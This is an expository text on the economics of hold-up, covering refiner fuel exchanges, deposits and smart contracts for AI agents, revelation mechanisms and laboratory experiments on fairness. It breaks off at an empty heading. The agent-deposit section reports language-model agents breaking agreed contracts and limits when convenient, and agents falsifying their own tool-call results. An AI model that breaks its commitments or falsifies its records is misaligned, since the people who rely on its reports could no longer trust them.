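Two firms don't need to hand over collateral if each invests for the other's benefit. Williamson's main example is the exchange of fuel between Canadian oil refiners. Under an agreement first signed in 1963, Imperial Oil supplied Shell in the Maritimes, on the Atlantic coast, and Shell supplied Imperial in Montreal. Refining is much cheaper at large scale, so a company that wanted to sell under its own brand in both regions could save money by buying from a rival in one of them.

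A refiner that supplies a rival for years has to build extra capacity, which stands idle if the rival leaves. A cash deposit from the rival would cover this loss, but the supplier might seize it. In an exchange, the two refiners supply each other, so each builds capacity for the other and keeps possession of what it built.

In Williamson's example, fuel costs 1 to make, the agreed price is 2, and the resale value drops to 1.90. A refiner that only buys will cancel, because it would lose 0.10 on each unit, although the fuel is worth 0.90 more than it costs to make. A refiner that also sells to its partner would lose that sale too, and with it a margin of 1, so it continues and gains 0.90. If the resale value drops to 0, both refiners want to stop, as they should. The arrangement relies on prices in the two regions moving together and on both refiners having made specific investments, since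 a refiner with general-purpose equipment earns less on its own sales and would leave sooner.

Robert Bertrand, who was in charge of investigations under Canada's competition law, saw the agreements as a way of restricting competition. His 1981 study, *The state of competition in the Canadian petroleum industry*, quoted the companies' internal documents. In one, Gulf said the industry would let in a participant that had paid its "ante", meaning the capital for refining, distribution and sales. Firms that hadn't paid got no fuel or got it on worse terms. Imperial complained that Shell had been growing too fast in the Maritimes, and renewed their agreement only with a price penalty if Shell exceeded "normal growth rates" and a general bar on Shell buying from others to supply the region.

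Williamson answers that the ante was a hostage. A firm with no refinery had nothing at risk, so it paid more, like the buyer who pays 50 in the table. Shell reasoned in its notes that its investment in Montreal was, through the exchange, also an investment in the Maritimes, and so paid its entrance fee. On this reading, the limits on growth kept both sides equally dependent, because a partner that grew large enough could build its own plant and leave. Bertrand also objected that the agreements revealed rivals' plans and let large firms pressure small ones, but Williamson points out that any long-term supply contract between rivals would do the same.

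The growth penalty is the hardest part to explain as security alone, since firms dividing up a market would want the same clause. And if the ante was only security, an independent distributor could have offered another kind, such as a promise to pay for a minimum quantity, but Williamson gives no example of a refiner accepting one. He allows that an exchange can both provide security and divide a market. He finds the security explanation more plausible if the exchange is long-term, takes up a significant share of a plant's capacity and involves large economies of scale, and less plausible if the industry is concentrated and hard to enter.

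### Deposits that software holds

AI agents can put up money as a hostage. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that they will have to, because nobody can take an agent to court. It proposes that they trade through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that no single party can alter it. The program holds the money in escrow and pays it out when stated conditions are met, so neither trading partner can simply keep it.

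Without a penalty, today's agents often break their promises. The language-model agents tested in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) violated contracts when it was convenient. Instructing them not to reduced the violations but often substantially lowered the value achieved. An early experiment, *FRP-38*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 ways to bind themselves in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rose markedly in the simpler games, but results varied in the complex ones. In an apple-harvesting game, GPT-4 agents sometimes agreed to limit their harvest, then exceeded the limit and paid the penalty. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a task in which each agent posts a deposit of 2 and loses it if it breaks the agreement.

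Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a deposit system that protects people against the agents they use. An agent's provider registers promises, such as that the agent will email only people on a list, and locks up money to back them. A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim and posts a bond, and an independent verifier checks the agent's log against the rule. The user gets a fixed payout if the claim succeeds and loses the bond to the provider if it fails. The provider also loses the claim if it doesn't produce an intact log within three days.

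On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. The rate rose to 79.8 per cent when the agent's software recorded permissions and security details in a structured form. Hua and colleagues did not test whether a deposit changes behaviour, but the detection rate affects how large a deposit must be. If a party gains 14 by breaking a promise and loses its deposit 63.6 per cent of the time, the deposit must be more than 22 to outweigh the gain. At 79.8 per cent, it must be about 17.6.

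The system can also take a deposit from an innocent provider, because its false-positive rate was about 7 per cent. If users filed a claim after every clean session, they would win roughly one time in 14, so the bond has to be at least about 8 per cent of the payout to make this unprofitable. Users can also trick an agent into breaking a promise and collect the money. Hua and colleagues accept this because an agent should follow its rules whatever a user types, but the trick closely resembles the provoked cancellation that worried Williamson.

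*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a way to compensate for damage such as an agent deleting too many database records. The software first tries to restore the data, and a deposit then pays for any remaining loss. In a controlled database test, this cut uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repair alone. An ordinary escrow account run by one company did exactly as well. Using a blockchain helps only if the parties don't trust that company to hold the money.

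### What the code can't read

A program can take a deposit only on the basis of facts it receives as data. A missed deadline is easy to check. Under the design in *AgentCity* (2026), an agent that fails to submit a required proof in time loses 50 units of its stake by default. A rule against paying a certain account is also easy to check, but Hua and colleagues exclude rules that need interpretation, such as never paying people the user dislikes. Bindschaedler and colleagues send disputed or poorly documented losses to arbitrators, and exclude leaked data and irreversible transfers.

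Blockchain programs get facts about the outside world from services called oracles. With one common type, described in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), somebody posts a claim with a bond, and the claim stands unless someone disputes it in time. This relies on people having a reason to check. By Bindschaedler and colleagues' formula, if each side's bond is 10 and checking costs 4, a challenge is profitable only when the challenger is more than 70 per cent sure of winning. Small claims may go unchecked. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), attackers who manipulated oracles took more than $400 million from blockchain finance services in 2022.

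Agents can falsify records too. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation found that agents had altered the results of their own tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed. Hua and colleagues' system protects the log only against later changes, so it relies on the original being accurate.

In the running example, suppose the buyer locks 15 in escrow before the seller starts, and the escrow software can't verify whether the seller adapted the unit. If the software pays on delivery, the seller collects the 15 even for a plain unit, as with a flat price. If it pays only when the buyer approves the unit and otherwise refunds the money, the buyer can still reject the adapted unit and offer 1, so the deposit doesn't prevent the hold-up.

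An independent evaluator could inspect the unit and report the result to the software. If the evaluator is honest, the seller adapts and both sides end with 7. But the seller would gain 8 by getting a plain unit approved, and the buyer would gain 14 by getting an adapted one rejected and then paying 1 for it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in trade between AI agents, warns of both frauds in systems where one agent judges another's work. One remedy it lists is requiring evaluators to post their own deposits. In this example, the deposit would have to exceed 14, and somebody would still have to decide whether the evaluator had lied.

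## Mechanisms that reveal what a court cannot see

An evaluator who inspects the unit can lie, so someone has to check the evaluator. But the buyer and the seller already know whether the seller adapted the unit, and a contract can give them reasons to reveal it. John Moore and Rafael Repullo described a general procedure for writing such contracts in 1988. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that this procedure lets a contract depend on facts no court can check, which removes the usual explanation of why hold-up is hard to prevent.

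A court can't see what the unit is worth to the buyer. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) explain in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* that it can see what the parties announce, and that a contract can set the price based on the announcement. But it is difficult to get the parties to announce honestly.

### A report, a challenge and a test

In the running example, the buyer and seller sign a contract with an arbitrator before the seller decides whether to adapt the unit. After that decision, the buyer reports its value. A report of 22 sets the price at 21, and a report of 10 sets it at 9. The seller can challenge a report of 10. If it does, the buyer immediately pays a fine, say 10, and may then buy the unit at 16. If the buyer buys, the seller gets the 16 and the buyer's fine. If the buyer declines, they don't trade, the seller also pays a fine of 10, and the arbitrator keeps both fines.

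The offer of 16 tests whether the buyer's unit is adapted. A buyer with an adapted unit gains 6 by accepting, and it has lost the fine either way. A buyer with a plain unit would lose 6, so it refuses.

| Unit | Buyer's report | What happens next | Seller | Buyer | Arbitrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted | 22 | Trade at 21 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Adapted | 10 | No challenge, trade at 9 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
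| Adapted | 10 | Challenge, buyer accepts 16 | 18 | −4 | 0 |
| Adapted | 10 | Challenge, buyer refuses | −18 | −10 | 20 |
| Plain | 10 | No challenge, trade at 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain | 10 | Challenge, buyer refuses | −10 | −10 | 20 |

The seller challenges a false report because doing so raises its payoff from 1 to 18. It doesn't challenge an honest report because doing so would lower its payoff from 9 to −10. A buyer with an adapted unit can therefore expect a challenge if it lies. With a fine of F, lying gives the buyer 22 − 16 − F = 6 − F and honesty gives it 1, so any fine above 5 makes lying worse for the buyer than honesty.

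The seller now ends with 13 if it adapts the unit and 9 if it doesn't, so it adapts. Nobody pays a fine, and together they get the full 14. The buyer gets only 1, so it wouldn't sign unless the seller paid it something at the start. A payment of 10 leaves the buyer with 11 and the seller with 3, the same split that the buyer's unenforceable promise of 11 would have achieved.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) prove in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* that the procedure extends to many possible values and, with large enough fines, can enforce any schedule of prices that doesn't fall as the value rises. If it works in practice, firms have much less reason to merge, exchange hostages or worry about who owns the workshop. But Maskin himself asked in 2002 why nobody seemed to be using such contracts.

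The test relies on the buyer considering only the consequences of its current choice. The buyer accepts the 16 because its fine is already sunk, just as a seller in a hold-up accepts a poor price because its cost is already sunk. The seller would never challenge if it expected the buyer to refuse the 16 regardless, and the buyer could then report 10 every time and pay 9 for an adapted unit.

### What renegotiation does to the test

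Suppose a buyer lies about an adapted unit, pays the fine and refuses to buy at 16. The contract then rules out trade, but the seller still has a unit worth 22 to this buyer and nothing to anyone else. If they make a new deal that splits the value equally, the buyer pays 11. The buyer therefore gains 11 by refusing and only 6 by accepting, so it refuses, and the seller pays a fine even though its challenge was justified.

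A lower offer might fix this. The buyer would accept any price below what it expects to pay in the later bargain, which is 11 for an adapted unit and 5 for a plain one. It would therefore accept an offer of 8 only for an adapted unit, and a fine above 13 would deter lying. But if the buyer names the price in the later bargain, it expects to pay about 1 for either unit, so its response to an offer would not reveal which unit it is.

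The fines are also open to manipulation. The arbitrator earns 20 when a challenge fails, so it has reason to strike a private deal with a buyer who promises to refuse. The contract could avoid this by leaving out the arbitrator and having the two parties pay fines only to each other, but then a 1999 result by Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch applies. As *Bounded Rationality as an Essential Ingredient of the Holdup Problem* (Erlei and Roß, 2014) summarises it, no contract solves the hold-up problem when an investment benefits the partner and the parties can't commit not to renegotiate.

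The running example shows why. The buyer and seller end up trading whatever the contract says, because they renegotiate any outcome that wastes the unit. After the investment they are dividing a fixed sum, 22 if the unit is adapted and 10 if it is plain, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The unit's value affects the seller's revenue only if the contract leaves them without a trade and they have to bargain. If they then split the sum equally, an adapted unit brings the seller 6 more than a plain one.

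Suppose some series of reports and challenges guarantees the seller 15 for an adapted unit. The same moves with a plain unit would guarantee the seller at least 15 − 6 = 9. Adapting therefore earns the seller at most an extra 6, the same as with no contract, and costs 8.

### Investments that ordinary contracts can protect

Contracts do much better when the investment lowers the investor's own costs. Rogerson's solution needs this kind of investment and has the parties send messages to a central agent. Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt showed in 1995 that an option contract can be enough. Their result assumes that bargaining follows the outside option principle. It also needs a penalty for breach high enough to give one party the whole gain from any renegotiation, and courts often refuse to enforce high penalties.

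In *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (1996), Edlin and Reichelstein found that a plain contract for a fixed quantity at a fixed price can solve the hold-up problem even if the parties share the gains from renegotiating. Suppose a coal mine can buy a $90,000 machine that lowers its digging cost by $1 a ton. The power station it supplies is equally likely to need 50,000 or 150,000 tons, so the machine saves $100,000 on average. Without a contract, if the two split the gains equally, the mine keeps only $50,000 of this on average, so it won't buy the machine.

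Suppose the mine and the station sign a contract for 100,000 tons that a court will order both to carry out. If the station needs 150,000 tons, the mine keeps the full saving on the contracted tons and half the saving on the other 50,000, or $125,000. That is $25,000 less than the machine saves, and Edlin and Reichelstein call this shortfall a hold-up tax. If the station needs only 50,000 tons, the two bargain over cancelling the rest. The mine could have saved $100,000 by insisting on delivering everything, and it gives up half the saving on the 50,000 tons it never digs. It therefore keeps $75,000, which is $25,000 more than the machine saves. This excess is a breach subsidy. Across the two cases the mine keeps an average of $100,000, the same as the machine's average saving, so it buys the machine whenever it is worth buying.

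The contract has to set the right quantity. A contract for 150,000 tons would bring the mine $125,000 on average, and the mine would then buy machines that cost more than they save.

Carbon County Coal asked for an order to perform, which lawyers call specific performance, and didn't get it. In Edlin and Reichelstein's model, such an order lets a mine bargain for extra money in bad years, which offsets what it loses to hold-up in good ones. They assume that the parties bargain at no cost, which may be optimistic for a station losing money on every ton.

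Courts order performance less often than they award expectation damages, which give the victim of a breach the profit it would have made. To set damages, a court has to estimate the victim's costs or valuation, whereas to order performance it only has to observe delivery and payment. Damages can protect a single investor as well as an order to perform can. If both sides invest, damages generally can't protect both, because only the victim of the breach collects the subsidy. An order to perform can give both sides the right incentives if each investment raises the value or cuts the cost of every unit by the same amount and the bargaining shares stay constant.

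These results don't help the seller in the running example, whose adaptation does nothing for its own costs.

Ilya Segal and, separately, Hart and Moore showed in 1999 that when the trade is complex, contracts can fail to protect even an investment that lowers the investor's own costs. If the parties will need one of many possible goods and can't tell in advance which, a contract that names a good today will almost certainly name the wrong one, and they will renegotiate it. As the number of possible goods grows, the advantage of the best contract over no contract shrinks towards zero.

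### A slight doubt about the value

The challenge procedure also works only if both parties know the value and each knows that the other knows it. Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and co-authors showed in 2012 that the procedure can fail when this condition is not quite met.

Suppose for the moment that chance decides whether a unit is worth 22 or 10 to the buyer, with equal odds. Each party judges the value for itself, and the buyer is wrong once in 100 times and the seller twice. The seller judges a unit to be worth 22, but the buyer reports 10. If the buyer always reports honestly, the buyer must have judged the unit to be worth 10. When they disagree like this, the buyer is right about two times in three, so the unit is worth about 14 on average. A buyer who understands this would still refuse to pay 16, and the seller would lose the fine.

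A seller who trusts the buyer therefore lets the report stand. A buyer who sees a unit worth 22 can then report 10 and save 12, so honest reporting can't last. Making the errors rarer doesn't help, because the odds in a disagreement would be the same if the buyer erred once in 10,000 times and the seller twice. With no errors, a report of 10 for an adapted unit could only be a lie, but any chance of error gives the buyer an innocent explanation.

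### What people did with it

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, report that large fines provoke people to retaliate even against justified challenges. They ran the experiments in Melbourne with university students, who had a new partner in every round. A seller could spend 30 to make a good worth 120 to the buyer, or 120 to make one worth 260. The buyer then reported the good's value, from 100 to 300 in steps of 20, and a higher report meant a higher price. If the seller challenged the report, the buyer was fined 250 and offered the good at 5 above the reported value. With high spending and an honest report, each side would earn 70. Without the mechanism, theory predicted that the seller would choose low spending, leaving the buyer with 50 and the seller with 40.

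Sellers chose high spending in only 57 per cent of the 460 trades. After high spending, 54 per cent of buyers told a small lie. Sellers challenged 18 per cent of reports of 240, the smallest possible lie. In the 2014 account, buyers refused the offer after about 80 per cent of challenges.

The refusals look like retaliation because it cost the buyer very little. A buyer who reported 240 could buy at 245, for a gain of 15. Refusing gave up that gain but took 745 from the seller: the price of 245, the buyer's own fine of 250, which would have gone to the seller, and the seller's fine of 250. A buyer would therefore refuse if it was willing to lose 2 cents to take a dollar from the seller. Retaliation was more expensive for the seller. Challenging a buyer who would refuse cost the seller 425 and the buyer 335, or $1.27 for each dollar the buyer lost.

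Both sides predicted this. After high spending, 82 per cent of buyers thought a challenge to a report of 240 unlikely or impossible, and about 72 per cent of sellers facing a small lie thought it unlikely or impossible that the buyer would accept the offer. Fehr and colleagues reject the idea that buyers refused by mistake, because careless buyers would also have accepted offers they should have refused. Buyers who had seemed more vengeful in a questionnaire two weeks earlier were more likely to tell small lies.

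Revenge is more expensive in the running example. With a fine of 10, a lying buyer gives up 6 to make the seller lose 36, which is about 17 cents per dollar of damage. A fine of 100 would reduce this to 3 cents, so a larger fine makes retaliation cheaper, although in theory it is harmless.

When Fehr and colleagues tried a substantially lower fine, only 34.5 per cent of reports were honest, and buyers still refused 65 per cent of the offers that followed a small lie. Pairs who could drop the arbitrator kept it in 36 per cent of cases.

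In another version, they cut every price by 20 to make honesty more attractive to buyers. High spending rose to 75 per cent, and small lies after high spending fell to 16 per cent. But buyers still refused most justified challenges. The average pair lost 7.9 in the first five rounds and earned 97.9 in the next five, slightly more than the 90 that theory predicted without the mechanism.

After high spending in this version, 38 per cent of buyers reported more than the true value. Some did so because they feared that the seller would challenge an honest report. The fear is reasonable, because in the running example a false challenge cuts an honest buyer's payoff from 1 to −10. A seller able to commit to challenging unless the buyer pays extra could demand nearly 11, so a contract meant to prevent hold-up would make a committed demand possible.

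Fehr and colleagues then redesigned the procedure to make use of the seller's anger. The buyer and the seller report at the same time, and if the reports differ, the seller immediately pays a fine. The seller then decides whether to challenge the buyer, with no risk of a further fine. A seller who has just been fined because the buyer lied has reason to be angry and less to lose by challenging. With the fines of the original experiment, a challenge that the buyer refuses would cost the seller 175 instead of 425. In the published article, they report that the new mechanism achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency. They also show that, for some fines and temperaments, the buyer and the seller can settle on the same false report in a case where the original procedure would have produced only honest ones.

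One could try to remove retaliation by ensuring that neither party's report changes the other's payoff. In the setting they analyse, this leaves only fixed-price contracts in which at most one party decides whether to trade. If both the value and the cost can vary, the contract can't let either party make that choice, and it gives neither a reason to invest for the other's benefit.

### Mistakes, and simpler alternatives

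Erlei and Roß attribute the failures in their experiment to players' mistakes. Forty students played for ten rounds. Sellers could spend 30 to raise the good's value from 50 to 100, and buyers could spend 15 to lower the seller's cost from 30 to 10. Buyers then reported their value and sellers their cost, and each could challenge the other's report. The person challenged paid 60, and a challenger whose claim failed the test paid 120.

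Only 17 of the 200 pairings followed the path that theory predicted. Sellers invested 48 per cent of the time and buyers 65 per cent, and about a third of the reports were false. In 44 of 123 tests, the person challenged made the choice that lost money. For example, 40 per cent of challenged buyers whose good was worth 50 bought it for 60. A model in which people make mistakes less often when they would lose more money fitted the results much better than a model of perfect rationality.

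| Arrangement in Erlei and Roß's experiment | Average total per pair |
| --- | --- |
| Both invest and nobody pays a fine (theory) | 245 |
| One firm buys the other, and only the owner can invest | 231 |
| Nobody invests and nobody challenges (theory) | 220 |
| Reports and challenges | 186 |

The totals include the 100 that each player received every round. Integration could never reach the best outcome because the party that sold its firm couldn't invest, but owners invested about 85 per cent of the time. The supposedly perfect mechanism left people worse off than if they had ignored hold-up.

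Retaliation seems to have mattered less here than in Melbourne. About three quarters of challenged buyers with a good worth 100 bought it at 60. The two experiments may still be compatible, because refusing would have cost these buyers 40, compared with 15 for a Melbourne buyer who had told the smallest lie. People made mistakes in both experiments, and they took revenge when it cost them little.

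In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016) tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism with and without a small uncertainty about the good's value. Many people lied even when both sides knew the value exactly. An earlier version, *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information* (2014), attributes the lying to people's belief that the other side would act irrationally. Fehr and colleagues say the experiment also confirmed the theoretical prediction that doubt about the value makes the mechanism perform worse.

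Yi-Chun Chen, Richard Holden and co-authors later designed a simpler two-stage mechanism in which both parties report at the same time. They found that it produced mostly honest reports in the laboratory, including under slight uncertainty, and could induce both sides to invest. So the poor results of the older procedure don't rule out every contract of this type.

### Software that won't renegotiate

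Holden and the legal scholar Anup Malani argue that blockchains can give these contracts the commitment they need. Courts let parties change a contract by mutual consent and are wary of penalties, so the parties can't easily rely on a clause that imposes large fines. If both parties lock up money in a smart contract before the investment, the program can collect the fines without a court, and neither party can stop it. The program could also destroy the money, which removes the arbitrator who might take a bribe.

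But the program can't stop the parties from trading the unit afterwards. If the buyer refuses the 16 and the program takes both fines, the seller still has a unit that only this buyer wants. Any deal they expect to make then changes the buyer's answer to the test, and the test fails if the buyer would set the price in that deal. A program could prevent this for a purely digital good by holding the only copy and deleting it, but it couldn't do so for a machine part on the seller's shelf.

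A court might also treat the fine as an unlawful penalty and order one party to repay what the program took. Holden and Malani expect some resistance of this kind, but think courts may respect the choice of sophisticated parties who committed themselves in advance.

The laboratory evidence is a harder objection. In the Melbourne experiment, the rules enforced the fines automatically, and the parties couldn't renegotiate over a refused good because it was gone. They had all the commitment that a blockchain could offer, but buyers still lied, sellers still hesitated to challenge them, and most pairs dismissed the arbitrator when they could.

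## Laboratory experiments on fairness, promises and investment

Buyers in the Melbourne experiment gave up money to punish sellers who had challenged them, and their anger spoiled a contract meant to protect the seller's investment. Without a contract, the same kind of anger can protect the seller. A buyer who expects the seller to refuse an insulting price, even at a cost, has a reason to offer a better one. The seller benefits as if it had committed to refusing low offers, although it never chose to.

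In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) measured how much this helps in a game with 206 students at the Stockholm School of Economics. One student, the seller, could spend 60 Swedish kronor (about $7) to create 100 kronor. If the seller invested, an anonymous partner in another room, the buyer, proposed how to divide the 100. The seller could accept or refuse. After a refusal, neither got any of the 100, and the seller had still spent the 60. Each pair played once. If both cared only about money, the buyer would offer about 1 and the seller wouldn't invest, as in the running example.

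In the basic version, 14 of 40 sellers invested. Buyers offered them 49 on average, and the most common offer was 80, which repays the seller's 60 and splits the remaining 40 equally. In ordinary bargaining games, where nobody has invested, Western players very rarely offer more than half, so these buyers were apparently allowing for the seller's cost. But five of the 14 buyers offered 20 or less. Sellers refused the three lowest offers, including two of 10. The average investor lost 13 kronor, much less than the 59 that theory predicts.

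### How much a taste for fairness protects the seller

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain these results with a 1999 model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Satisfaction in the model is

own payoff − α × (amount behind the other) − β × (amount ahead of the other).

Here α measures how much a person minds being behind and β how much they mind being ahead.

In the running example, suppose the seller has spent 8 on adapting the unit and the buyer offers a price p. If the seller accepts, it ends with p − 8 and the buyer with 22 − p, so the seller is 30 − 2p behind. If it refuses, it is 8 behind. It accepts when p is at least 22α/(1 + 2α). A seller with α = 1 refuses anything below 7.33, and one with α = 4, the strongest dislike of being behind that Fehr and Schmidt allow for, refuses anything below 9.78. The minimum stays below 11 for every α, because at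 a price of 11 the seller ends with 3 and the buyer with 11, which is the same gap of 8 as if the seller refuses.

A buyer who knows that α is 1 pays 7.33 instead of 1, but the seller still shouldn't adapt the unit. By the same reasoning it would get 3.33 for a plain unit, so adapting raises the price by 4 and costs 8. With a stronger dislike of inequality, adapting raises the price by more than 4 but always by less than 6. Ellingsen and Johannesson prove a similar result for their game. A selfish buyer offers the least the seller will accept, which leaves the seller no more satisfied than if it had refused, lost its investment and ended up behind the buyer. The seller's taste for fairness therefore makes hold-up less severe, but the seller still does better not to invest.

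A buyer's dislike of being ahead can have a larger effect. Each extra 1 the buyer keeps puts it 2 further ahead of the seller, so a buyer whose β is above one half prefers to share equally. In the running example it pays 15, which leaves both sides with 7. A seller sure of meeting such a buyer adapts the unit, since a plain one would earn it only 5. If some buyers are selfish and pay 1 for any unit, the seller gains 2 by adapting for a fair buyer and loses 8 by adapting for a selfish one, so adapting is worthwhile only if at least four buyers in five are fair.

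In the model, investing in the Stockholm game is worthwhile for sellers only if at most a quarter of buyers are entirely selfish. Fehr and Schmidt put the share at 30 per cent, so the model predicts that no seller would invest. Some did, and Ellingsen and Johannesson suggest that they may have misjudged other people, made mistakes, or enjoyed taking part. Other versions of the game bring out less trust or generosity. The Economics Network's *Case 3* describes a classroom hold-up game in which backward induction predicts behaviour well, unlike in most bargaining games of this type.

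Sellers who would refuse a low offer also protect those who wouldn't, because the buyer usually can't tell them apart. When sellers could send messages, an offer of about 60 was close to the best choice for a purely selfish buyer, given how often sellers refused lower offers. A seller known to care only about money, such as a software agent set to maximise profit, would lose this protection.

### Promises and threats

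In two further versions of the game, one player could write a message. In one version, the seller could send it with its investment, and in the other, the buyer could send it before the seller decided. Players could write whatever they liked, and the messages were not binding.

| | No message | Message from seller | Message from buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
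| Average offer (kronor) | 49 | 63 | 70 |
| Average profit of those who invested (kronor) | −13 | −6 | +9 |

In both versions, more sellers invested, though the increase was statistically significant only when the seller wrote. Offers rose most when the buyer wrote, and this was the only case in which investors made money on average.

Nine of the 21 sellers who invested and sent a message threatened to refuse anything below a stated amount. Four buyers complied. The other five offered less, and four of those sellers accepted anyway, including one who took 30 after threatening to refuse anything below 80. In the other version, 17 of the 30 buyers promised an explicit share, either 80 or 70. Ten of them met a seller who invested, and all ten kept their promises.

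Sellers didn't trust these promises as much as they could have. They invested after 10 of the 17 promises and after 6 of the 13 other messages, a small difference for a sample this size. According to the study, sellers relied on their own threats as much as on the buyer's promises, although the promises were more reliable.

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by adding a personal cost of breaking one's word, which they estimate at about 24 kronor, with a wide margin of error (4 to 44). Suppose a buyer has promised 80 but could get away with offering 33. Breaking the promise would gain the buyer 47 kronor, more than the cost of 24, so a selfish buyer would break it. A buyer with β = 0.25 dislikes getting further ahead, so each extra krona is worth half as much. The 47 kronor are then worth only 23.5, so this buyer keeps the promise.

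A taste for fairness makes buyers keep their promises more readily, but it reduces what sellers gain from making threats. To a seller with α = 1, each extra krona is worth three times as much, because it also narrows the gap with the buyer by two kronor. This seller would refuse anything below 33 even without making a threat. If it has threatened to hold out for more, a cost of 24 for backing down raises its minimum by only 8, to 41. At that cost, no seller in the model can credibly refuse 50, let alone the 60 needed to recover the investment.

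The model doesn't fit every result. Three sellers who had sent messages refused offers of 50, 60 and 75, which would fit the model only if breaking their word cost them more than 50. The researchers suspect that the one who refused 75 hadn't understood the offer. Another possible explanation is that people can spot insincere messages, so that buyers ignored only empty threats and sellers believed only honest promises. Ellingsen and Johannesson doubt that people can do this with a short written note, but they say that settling the question would take a different experiment.

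The effect of promises is at least consistent with a much larger body of evidence. Ellingsen and Johannesson cite a 1995 review by David Sally of 130 experiments on social dilemmas, in which communication raised cooperation more than any other factor that shouldn't matter in theory. Almost all of those experiments allowed promises but not threats.

### When neither side has the last word

The buyer in these experiments could make a final offer. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Is There a Hold-up Problem?*, also studied a more balanced form of bargaining, the Nash demand game. In this game, both sides write down a claim at the same time. Each side gets what it claimed if the two claims add up to no more than the total. Otherwise, both get nothing.

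Such a game has many possible outcomes. If both sides in the running example expect a price of 15 for the adapted unit, the seller claims 15 and the buyer claims 7. These claims use up the whole 22, and neither side gains by changing its claim. Claims of 11 each are just as stable. The seller adapts if it expects the first outcome, but not if it expects the second and could get 5 for a plain unit. Ellingsen and Robles therefore argue that the standard prediction of underinvestment depends heavily on which bargaining game a theorist assumes and how the theorist picks among its possible outcomes.

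In the experiment, without messages, few sellers invested and the two sides often failed to agree. A message from either side helped them coordinate, though not perfectly, and most successful agreements were fair. Sellers did at least as well when the buyer wrote the message as when they wrote it themselves. A message can help without binding anyone, because the other side only has to learn from it which of several stable divisions to expect.

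### Whether the sunk cost counts

Prices of 15 and 11 are both equal splits, but 15 divides what remains after the seller's cost of 8, while 11 ignores that cost. A buyer who pays 11 may sincerely believe in sharing equally, but a seller who expects that price leaves the unit plain. So even a fair buyer can discourage the investment if its idea of fairness ignores sunk costs.

*Time Is Not Money* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2009) reports a bargaining experiment on investments of time and money. Almost all participants asked for compensation for money they had put in, but a third asked nothing for their time. A supplier whose investment consists mostly of staff learning how a customer works may therefore get less than one that bought a machine.

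Davis and Leider (2015), in *Contracts and Capacity Investment in Supply Chains*, found that an even split of revenue can discourage investment. Their 230 participants played ten rounds as retailers and suppliers. A supplier could deliver 10 units, or pay 35 to raise its capacity to 20. The retailer earned 10 in revenue per unit sold and was equally likely to need 10 or 20 units. Expanding therefore added 50 to expected revenue at a cost of 35.

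In the first version, the two sides bargained freely for four minutes after the supplier decided whether to expand. On average, they agreed to give the supplier 50.6 per cent of the revenue. With half the revenue, a supplier earns 50 if it doesn't expand and 75 − 35 = 40 on average if it does. Suppliers expanded about 30 per cent of the time.

Other participants signed a contract before the supplier decided whether to expand. With a single price per unit, 35 per cent of suppliers expanded. A separate price for the extra units raised this to 43 per cent, and a minimum order raised it to 52 per cent. When the retailer instead promised a fixed fee that the supplier would lose if it did not expand, 87 per cent expanded.

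In theory, the last three contracts could each make expansion worthwhile and give both sides the same profit. Davis and Leider attribute the difference in results to what they call superficial fairness. Whatever the contract, participants pushed the unit price towards 5, halfway between the supplier's production cost of 0 and the retailer's 10, and paid less attention to the other term. At a price of 5, expanding brings in an extra 25 on average, so the other term has to add at least 10. The average fee was 28, which was more than enough. The price of the extra units would have had to be at least 7 to do the same, but it averaged 5.43.

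Participants who saw their expected profits next to every offer agreed on much the same price and fee, so poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain those terms. The fee also worked fairly well in a form that would be easier to enforce. When the supplier lost it only by failing to fill a large order, which a court could check, 71 per cent of suppliers expanded.

A demand for fairness can create hold-up where selfish people would have none. *Hold-up induced by demand for fairness* reports an experiment on this possibility. Hold-up of this kind could arise in the running example when the seller names the price. If the buyer is selfish, the seller adapts the unit and charges almost 22. If the buyer refuses to pay more than half the unit's value, the seller gets only an equal split and doesn't adapt it. The buyer's willingness to refuse unfair terms then discourages investment, though a seller's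 can encourage it.

In the experiment, participants invested less than half the time. Partners typically did nothing to reward an investment, and investors' offers showed that they expected no reward. The partner ended up with all the extra expected profit. Participants judged fairness by how the money was divided and gave little credit to the person who had taken the risk. Further tests suggested that partners had not adopted this view simply because it suited them.

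This is hard to reconcile with the Stockholm buyers who offered 80, or with a 1994 experiment by Steven Hackett. In Hackett's experiment, both sides made investments that raised an uncertain joint surplus. They then bargained over the surplus, each with a veto, and the split varied with what each had invested. The conflicting results suggest that a seller can't count on a buyer to take its costs into account.

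### Who can refuse, and who owns the asset

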